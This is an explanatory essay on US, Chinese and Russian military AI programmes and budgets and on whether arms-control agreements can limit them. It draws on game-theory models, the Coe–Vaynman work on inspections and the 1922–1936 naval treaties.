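# Military AI rivalry between great powers and whether international agreements can do more than buy time

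## The military AI race and the claim that agreements only buy time

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed trained people, such as reading surveillance footage, proposing targets, steering drones, attacking computer networks and advising commanders. The United States and China lead its development, and Russia competes with less money. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, campaigners and some governments have pressed for arms control in this field, meaning any agreement, binding or not, by which states limit the development, number or use of weapons. Sceptics reply that rivals sign only agreements that require them to give up nothing, and that even a good agreement only postpones the competition. Critics made the same complaint about earlier agreements on battleships, nuclear missiles and landmines, which are old enough for their results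 to be judged.

### What armed forces want from AI

Drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. In April 2017 the US defence department set up Project Maven to train software to pick out people and objects in drone video. Its descendant, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of data and helps military staff choose targets. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, the department's 2027 budget request would support Maven and other systems as part of a wider effort to link the command networks of all the armed services.

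The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used Maven on a large scale in the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November, reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, though many officers worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets beforehand. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so how much the software contributed remains unknown.

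People approve what Maven proposes, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some navies and armies have long let machines do this in narrow cases, such as shooting down rockets aimed at a ship or a base. The newer interest is in very large numbers of cheap drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who expects the department to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target. Many such drones still have a human pilot, so these totals overstate the number of autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon also wants $4.5 billion for software that lets unmanned systems work together and work out the details of an operator's stated intent.

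Cyber operations and office work make up much of the rest. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the defence department's second name since September 2025) lists cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance as uses for its "pace-setting projects", which come from the US military AI strategy of January 2026. By far the largest AI item is $46 billion for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. The money would cover a central training site, regional centres next to the main military commands, and containers of computers for troops in the field. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its models plan repairs or rank targets. This technology is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, so anyone who drafts a limit on military AI has to say which uses it covers.

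### The money and the new command

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 44 per cent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The request includes $102.5 billion for what the department calls next-generation technology and autonomy, chiefly the $46 billion for compute and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. The drone money would go to a small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It is roughly four times the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The office's own funding would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*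 (2026), but that ratio overstates the growth because other offices bought most of the drones before.

Congress may provide little of this. The whole $102.5 billion is part of a separate $350 billion package that needs a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget law that a bare Senate majority can pass. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) called such a bill "likely off the table". A few days later, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that Republican leaders still hoped to pass one before they lost control of Congress in January, but that observers thought the full request was unlikely to succeed. The ordinary defence bill would provide far less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of it, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including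 an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Even that extra sum is 13 times what the group had in 2026.

The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than its budget. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, by the count in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", including powers over buying equipment. Hegseth cited Ukraine, where he saw the advantage in a system built to adapt quickly rather than in any one drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a memo of 30 November, the team in charge set deadlines of 7 January 2027 to propose a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 to begin operating. A new command of this type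 needs a law, but the team's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

China and Russia publish no comparable military AI budgets. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, much of it with private companies founded after 2010. That estimate was a minimum and is now five years old. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China's total military spending rose by about 7 per cent in 2024 and Russia's by 38 per cent, to $149 billion. The war in Ukraine drove the Russian increase, and how much of that increase went to AI is unknown.

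### Is this an arms race?

In the loose sense, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up or improve weapons in response to one another. Military AI competition fits that definition, because all three governments justify their programmes partly by what others are doing. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, applied a stricter standard in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and is closer to electricity than to a missile. He also argued that military competition over AI failed the usual scholarly test for an arms race.

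Scharre used a 1979 test for an arms race by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under this test, two or more states must show abnormal growth in military spending at the same time. The growth must come from the pressure of their rivalry rather than from unrelated domestic forces. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might qualify as comparable, interdependent rivals. But spending on AI was too low to meet the test. US defence spending on AI research in fiscal 2020 was estimated at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion.

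By 2026 the answer had come to depend on one vote in Congress. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) counts $58.5 billion for AI in the request, $46 billion of it from the doubtful package. Simple division gives these results:

| | Yardstick | 2027 as requested | 2027 without the $350 billion package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total US military spending | over 10 per cent a year | 44 per cent | about 9 per cent |
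| AI as a share of the total | 0.7 per cent in 2020 | 4 per cent | about 1 per cent |

Wallace's threshold excludes inflation but the growth figures include it, so the 9 per cent is further below the threshold than it looks. The AI shares are rougher, because the 2020 estimate covered only research and the newer count, Washington Technology warns, probably misses AI inside other programmes.

Even the full request would fit Wallace's definition poorly. Much of the increase is unrelated to AI competition, including $47 billion for munitions, nearly $49 billion for critical minerals, and $30 billion for barracks and other buildings in bad repair. China's growth of about 7 per cent is above normal but below the threshold, and Russia's surge is due to the war it is fighting. The United States is also not spending an ever larger share of its wealth on arms, as states in the classic races did. The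 Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its bill the largest annual discretionary defence investment in US history in real terms, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of national output, well under the Cold War average. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, although his best evidence, that military AI spending was trivial, was true in 2020 and no longer is.

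### The security dilemma

Scharre preferred to describe the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe and provokes a response. The table illustrates this dilemma with two rivals, A and B, who each decide whether to hold back or build a weapon. The numbers rank the outcomes for each rival from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
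|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Sometimes neither side wants the weapon for its own sake. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the first game makes joint restraint each side's first choice, so a state builds only because it fears the other will. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described that fear in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the machines decided badly. In this second game, good information about the rival may be enough to stop both sides from building, whereas in the first each side also needs to expect a penalty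 for doing so.

Repetition can supply the penalty. In a simple model, the ranks are yearly gains, and a state gives each year *w* times the weight of the year before, where *w* is between 0 and 1. A state that cheats gains 4 a year for *k* years, until its rival notices and builds too, after which both get 2 a year. Restraint, at 3 a year, is then the better choice only if *w*^*k* is at least one half. A *w* of 0.5 is enough if the rival notices within a year, but *w* must be about 0.87 if it takes five years. The payoffs are invented, but for a wide range of them, the longer a breach stays hidden, the more weight states must give to the future for an agreement to hold. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, is therefore important, but inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack.

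Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that a state may rationally arm even when it knows its rival will respond, for instance to deter an attack. Scharre feared two harms. First, war could speed up until leaders lose control of escalation, much as trading software has set off sudden crashes in financial markets. No authority above states could halt the fighting the way a regulator can halt trading. Second, armed forces could field systems before testing them properly. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In October 2026 Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away" to speed up the adoption of new technology. He did not single out safety tests, but a rival cannot know which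 rules will be cut.

### Four kinds of agreement

A ban is the simplest kind of agreement to check, since a single specimen of the weapon proves a breach, but it is the hardest to get from a state that relies on the weapon. Numerical limits let states keep a weapon up to a ceiling. This works for ships and missile launchers because inspectors can count them. Scharre points out that AI systems are hard to count, so a ceiling would probably have to apply to something physical, such as drones or chips.

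Rules on use restrict what soldiers may do with weapons, for example by requiring a person to approve each attack, but don't limit which weapons a state may have. Outsiders can seldom tell from the wreckage whether a person approved an attack. States can put any of these terms into a legally binding treaty or protocol, or into a political declaration, which states their intended conduct but creates no legal obligations. They can also put off the choice, as governments did in Geneva in November 2026, when they agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

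### What the sceptics claim, and the reply

"Agreements only buy time" combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that rivalry rules out limits that would make a state give up something it would otherwise have built or used. This claim rests on the prisoner's dilemma. If a treaty made a great power scrap weapons it wanted to keep, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

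Sceptics also say that the texts restate what states already do. Comparing each promise with the signatory's practice just before it signed would test this claim. The US defence department published ethical principles for AI in 2020, so a later declaration that repeated them would have added nothing to its commitments. A government that had no such principles might still have to change a good deal to keep the same promises.

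The remaining claim is that ministries, armed services and agencies, each with its own interests, and the lobbies around them settle what a government will accept before its diplomats negotiate. This bargaining is known as bureaucratic politics. US policy in 2026 gives the idea some support. Hegseth put Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Elon Musk among the directors of a project on the future of warfare. The Senate Armed Services Committee also put pressure on the Pentagon, proposing to withhold some of the autonomous warfare group's money until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required. Both examples concern budgets and advice rather than treaties. This claim could also be true while the other two are false, since a finance ministry that wants to save money, or a campaign that frightens legislators, can push a government to accept an effective limit.

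Defenders of agreements reply that buying time is useful. A 2019 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the Pentagon's testing methods came nowhere near assuring the safety of its AI. If testing takes years to catch up, a delay of some years is useful even if the competition then resumes. Shared rules may also help by giving governments a common standard for what counts as a breach. Scharre wanted joint declarations, codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures for such reasons, and he thought costly signals, such as money spent on testing, would persuade rivals more than words. He also conceded that China and Russia might not engage in good faith. This is the weak point of the defenders' reply, because a rival can use the same years to prepare a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits, so the value of a delay depends on who uses it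 and for what.

Four questions, put to each agreement in turn, can test both views:

1. What did the text stop a party from doing? The comparison is with what that party was building or planning when it signed, as far as the records show.
2. How long did the limit hold? Some limits fail while the treaty is still in force, and some outlast it.
3. What did the parties do with the time? They may have saved money, improved their tests or built trust. They may also have moved the competition to weapons that the text left out.
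4. Who shaped it at home? That means the ministries, armed services, companies, legislators and campaigns that decided what a government could sign, and what they received for their consent.

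## Why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons

Two rivals that can foresee how an arms race between them will end could agree to that outcome at once and save the money, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat this as a puzzle. They put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of global output. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, since restraint is worthwhile only if each side can spot a breach soon enough to punish it. But a state can remove that fear by giving its rival's inspectors enough access to see any breach at once. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states turn inspectors away.

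### A deal without inspections

The model has two states. B may build a new weapon, and A watches B and can respond. They bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each period. A starts each period by either offering a way to divide it or taking a costly action, which could be an attack, sanctions or building weapons of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and then accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to conflict. If B accepts, it may still invest in the weapon in secret. If the investment succeeds, both states learn of it. If it fails, B must invest again for another chance. A may or may not notice a failed attempt, but it never detects one that didn't happen.

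Without a deal B invests, because A will have to make a better offer to an armed B. Under a deal A makes the better offer straight away and withdraws it if B cheats. Suppose first that B admits no monitors, so that A has only its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight each state gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
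- λ is the chance that one period's investment gives B the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by having a deal.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict, over all future periods, once it has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to seek the weapon, which is the gain from having it times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the penalty. S is the most A can give B for complying, and A stops giving it if the weapon appears (chance λ) or if A catches a failed attempt (chance τ(1 − λ)).

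Some invented numbers show how this works. With δ = 0.95, the stake is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 over all periods. Suppose that without a deal the two would fight, leaving A with 15 and B with 3 and destroying 2, so that S = 2 and V = 3. With the weapon, B could expect W = 11, a gain of 8. Let λ = 0.05 and k = 0.1. The right-hand side is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.28, and the left-hand side is 0.095 + 1.805τ. A deal needs a τ of about 0.10, so A could miss nine attempts in ten. But B would run the risk again in every period, so if B kept cheating, A would catch it before it had the weapon about two times in three.

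Changing one number at a time gives a sense of what makes a deal harder:

| Change | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| The weapon arrives twice as fast (λ = 0.10) | 0.27 |
| The weapon brings a gain of 12, not 8 | 0.21 |
| Conflict destroys 1, not 2 (S = 1) | 0.26 |

Software is hard to limit because a state can finish and copy it quickly. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact, because ships are large and look unlike anything civilian. They also point out that a ceiling needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads shift the balance less if each side may keep a hundred than if each has promised to keep none.

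### How inspections can destroy the deal they verify

If A's own intelligence falls short, B can open itself to inspectors, who raise the chance of detection. If they did nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and the inspectors would not even have to be perfect. In practice they also see the layout of a base, the state of the troops and the habits of the guards. Such knowledge improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and B knows it. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two conditions:

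1. δ[λ + τₒ(1 − λ)]Sₒ ≥ −k + δλ[W − Vₒ]
2. 1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The first condition is the earlier one with new values for when B is open to inspection, where τₒ is the chance of detection with inspectors present, Vₒ is what B could expect from a conflict in which A used the inspectors' knowledge against it, and Sₒ is what that conflict would destroy. (If A would gain nothing by exploiting the knowledge, S and V keep their old values.) The second condition adds up what each state could get by walking out, with X as what A could expect from the same conflict. B could take this period's settlement, expel the inspectors and start to arm. A could attack while the inspectors' knowledge is still current. If those two prospects together exceed the value of the whole stake, no division of it will keep both states in the deal.

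In the example, A could expect 15 from a conflict with a closed B. If inspections raise this to 16 at B's expense, the left-hand side of the second condition is 19.3, under the limit of 20, and the first condition requires a detection chance of only 0.13. If inspections raise A's prospects to 17, the left-hand side is 20.3, and no deal is possible even if the inspectors catch every violation. The threshold is about 16.7, so knowledge worth less than a tenth of the stake is enough to prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

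In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, state B keeps monitors out even though its rival, state A, already knows that B is arming. B does this to protect its chances in a war, since it has no programme left to hide. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a secret weapon.

The size of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else is nearby. Plants that make nuclear material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without learning much about the army. Turning the material into a bomb is quick and could be done at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing. For example, the 2015 nuclear deal that the United States and other powers made with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested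 explosives.

### Iraq before the 2003 war

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though Saddam Hussein's government planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq and the United States would both have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

American intelligence could not provide the proof by itself. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. It also still had the scientists. Only very intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, but inspectors most needed access to the places and organisations that Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were big enough to hold a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special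 Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A neutral inspectorate could in principle have reported only on the weapons, but after the CIA had penetrated the UN teams, Iraq had no reason to believe that any inspectorate was neutral.

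There is strong evidence that fear for the regime drove the obstruction. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because the United States had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might have wanted him gone even if he had proved he had disarmed.

They find the same trade-off among great powers. Between the world wars, these powers limited battleships, which they could count from outside, but not armies or air forces. In the Cold War, they accepted inspectors only where the inspectors would see little beyond the weapons being limited. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

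### Which weapons are hardest to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked which technologies make the trade-off worst. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution, and rated each as high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judged it by physical features, whether military and civilian versions come from separate development programmes, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and its cost. Inspectors must look closely when military and civilian versions are alike, and if the technology is also in wide use, they will see a great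 deal besides what they came to check.

Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 make 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, usually narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

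Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons because attackers and defenders use the same tools. A company looking for holes in its own network runs the same scanning program as an intruder. Russia repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States opposed them each time. UN members agreed on norms in 2021, but these are not binding and include no verification.

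Vaynman and Volpe date drones' move into the dead zone to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Until the mid-2000s drones had almost no civilian uses, and the Predator, the armed American drone of the time, was unlike anything a company would buy. Export rules from 1987 already covered drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but by 2012 they applied to only 7 per cent of drone systems, and states agreed on no new limits. Some large military drones still have no civilian equivalent, but the cheap ones that the Pentagon wants in the hundreds of thousands often do.

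The pattern is plausible, but the claim of "almost no agreements" is based on five cases that the two authors coded themselves. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification is so poor, even though it bans an entire class of weapons. The absence of a treaty also does not prove that inspection was the obstacle. The United States may have opposed the Russian proposals because it was ahead.

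### Software and training clusters

Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of the 24 technologies because they excluded anything that only improves other weapons, but they still expect it to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors may have to read a system's code to tell whether it is military, and a state that shows its code may reveal how its other weapons and its companies' products work. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, which don't require inspecting the system, though a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

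Software is also hard to limit because a state can update a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre make this point in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, but they see more promise in controlling hardware. When they wrote in 2023, developers were training the leading models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A prohibited project would need chips on that scale, so controls could work even if a few chips got past them.

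A large training cluster is easier to find than a piece of code, but whether it is easier to limit depends on the rule. If the rule forbids only military training, an inspector cannot determine the cluster's purpose from its size, and switching between civilian and military use only requires loading a different program. Vaynman and Volpe rate high-performance computers as widely used and their military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart, the same combination as in the dead zone, though only in a quick comparison of excluded technologies. Inspectors inside a cluster might also see trade secrets and other military work.

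A cap on all large training runs avoids the need to tell military runs from civilian ones, but it harms the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice between the world wars, when the powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, but the vehicles were too valuable to give up. How much a state would lose by capping its AI companies therefore matters as much as how well anyone can count chips.

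Such a ceiling would also weaken over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, after three years the permitted chips could do what once took 16 times as many. A ceiling on training would also leave the models already in drones and targeting systems untouched, because a trained model needs far less computing to run than to train. Clusters are therefore a better target than software for limits on future models, but targeting them would do almost nothing to limit weapons that armed forces already have.

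### What past successes have in common

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) surveyed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the present. They concluded that success depends on whether states want a limit and are able to keep it.

States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Most states have given up gas. It has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to breathe, see and shoot, but an enemy can respond with gas of its own. Armies gave up even less under the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, because they may still use lasers that dazzle people briefly.

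A limit is easiest to keep when the line is clear, few states need to agree and each can see what the others do. Total bans have done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, states had banned gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Maritime law required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, which exposed the submarines to attack. Some limits fail by accident. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities for fear of retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

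Scharre and Lamberth found that it made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding. States showed restraint because they expected rivals to retaliate in kind. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which they cite, similarly found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always followed.

The survey partly supports the sceptics, since most successful bans cover weapons that armies could do without. But a weapon's value is easier to judge after states have given it up than before, so this pattern explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Most of the signs are bad for an agreement to limit AI. Many armed forces regard AI as decisive, and "no AI" is a much vaguer line than "no gas" because nobody agrees on where AI begins. Lamberth and Scharre note that states sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces rely on it.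 For software that proposes targets, that moment had passed by the time US forces used Maven against Iran.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Case studies depend on which cases the researcher picks. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covered treaties of every kind. Poirier and Hoffman summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, 82 of which gave enough detail to pool. Only treaties on trade and finance had measurable intended effects. Treaties on security did not, nor did those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters or the sea.

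Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the one design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds.

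The model predicts something similar to the result on transparency, although that result seems awkward for a theory built on monitoring. If A has nothing to withdraw, S is zero, so the left-hand side of the condition is also zero and B cheats even if A sees everything. Detection deters cheating only when a penalty follows. No court can impose a penalty on great powers, so it has to come from the rival.

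The meta-analysis has serious limits as evidence about arms agreements. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the bilateral ones between the United States and the Soviet Union. Poirier and Hoffman also say that many treaties may merely lack good studies, so finding no effect does not prove that they failed. It is hard to estimate how many weapons a state would have built without a treaty. States also choose which treaties to join. According to the pessimists in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, countries joined that treaty because they had little intention of building the bomb anyway. Such selection would make a treaty look more effective than it is, so it cannot explain why the security treaties showed no effect. But it does mean that a good record of compliance is,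 on its own, weak evidence that a treaty works.

### The objection from domestic politics

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition to arms control is a symptom of the dispute over inspections, whereas earlier scholars saw it as the main obstacle because legislators, officials and armed services can block a treaty. In their account, hawks in one country demand inspections strict enough to rule out cheating, the other country refuses them because they are dangerous, and the hawks then have good grounds to oppose the treaty. Coe and Vaynman also argue that some politicians' desire for superiority is not enough to explain the lack of agreements, since even those politicians should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, through a deal that locks it in.

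That reply assumes the state is a single actor for whom weapons are a cost. For a shipyard, a drone company or an air force, the same spending is income. In the worked example, if the people who decide bear none of the cost, k falls from 0.1 to zero and the minimum chance of detection needed for a deal rises from 0.10 to 0.16. If they gain 0.1 from each period's spending, that minimum rises to 0.21. Domestic interests can therefore prevent a deal that the available monitoring would otherwise support.

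They can also distort a government's view of how dangerous inspections are. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s concluded that their military resisted inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and then dropped their own opposition to inspections. The risk also fell in those years because the United States proposed narrower inspections that would expose fewer secrets, but Coe and Vaynman attribute the Soviet change largely to the leaders' new assessment of the risk.

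Vaynman and Volpe give politics a larger role, suggesting that it may matter a great deal where the technology poses few obstacles and much less in the dead zone. If so, politicians had a real choice about limiting missiles, but even two governments that both wanted to limit military AI might find no safe way to check compliance.

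## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan had the three strongest navies, and all three planned more battleships, the largest and most expensive weapons of the time. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, attributes the talks that followed mainly to a shared wish to save money, though the United States could have afforded an arms race and the other two could not. Treaties of 1922 and 1930 then limited the three fleets until the end of 1936.

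### What the Washington treaty limited

President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington in 1921, under pressure from a popular disarmament campaign led by Senator William Borah, a fellow Republican. In his opening speech, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes named the ships that each navy should scrap. American admirals disliked the plan. According to Braisted (1991), *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the US Navy on shipbuilding, had wanted American and British battle fleets of a million tons each, and Hughes proposed about half that.

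The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. Its text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or has guns larger than 8 inches in calibre. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
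|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Finished capital ships to scrap at once | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished or planned capital ships to give up | 13 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The finished American ships on the list were 13 to 20 years old, so scrapping them was a small loss. Giving up the unfinished ones was a greater sacrifice, although the treaty let navies turn a few of the hulls into carriers. No power could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, except that Britain could build two and France and Italy could build some replacements.

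Japan's admirals doubted that three-fifths of the American tonnage was enough to win a war in the Pacific. In return for accepting the ratio, Japan obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on most Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, so an American fleet sailing west would have nowhere to repair and resupply. The historian Roger Dingman, in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and could confirm press reports of what Tokyo needed.

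### Counting battleships from outside

The treaty had no inspectors. Each power only had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and how big the ship was. Coe and Vaynman cite a British Admiralty assessment that inspecting ship numbers and gun sizes was unnecessary, because nobody could seriously doubt the facts. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, which gave spies and newspapers time to notice and rivals time to respond. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought they would not matter.

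In 1927, British delegates revealed that their capital ships, which the 1922 treaty had listed at about 559,000 tons, came to about 604,000 by the treaty's standard measure. Britain had broken no rule, since existing ships could keep their national ratings. But the Americans had underestimated the fleet's weight by about 7 per cent, even though they had been able to count every British ship.

### The race moves to cruisers

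Cruisers are smaller, faster warships that scout for the battle fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. At Washington France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The delegates agreed only on a maximum size for a cruiser, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and left the numbers open. Navies soon built up to the maximum:

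| Heavy (8-inch) cruisers | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun before the treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1927 | 13 building | 2 begun, 6 more authorised | 8 building or projected |
| Allowed by the 1930 treaty | 15 | 18 | 12 |

Competition also continued in other classes. Between the armistice of November 1918 and April 1925, Japan began 45 submarines, the United States 33 and France 23, according to Admiralty figures in Hansard (1925), the record of the British Parliament. Some of these submarines predate the treaty, as do some of the plans for large cruisers. In 1920 a US admiral proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons, and Japan's programme of that year included 12 cruisers and 28 submarines.

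The treaty increased the existing demand for cruisers. With no new battleships, cruisers mattered more, and without bases in the western Pacific, the Americans wanted ships that could carry more fuel. Similarly, after a treaty capped missile launchers during the Cold War, weapons designers put several warheads on each missile.

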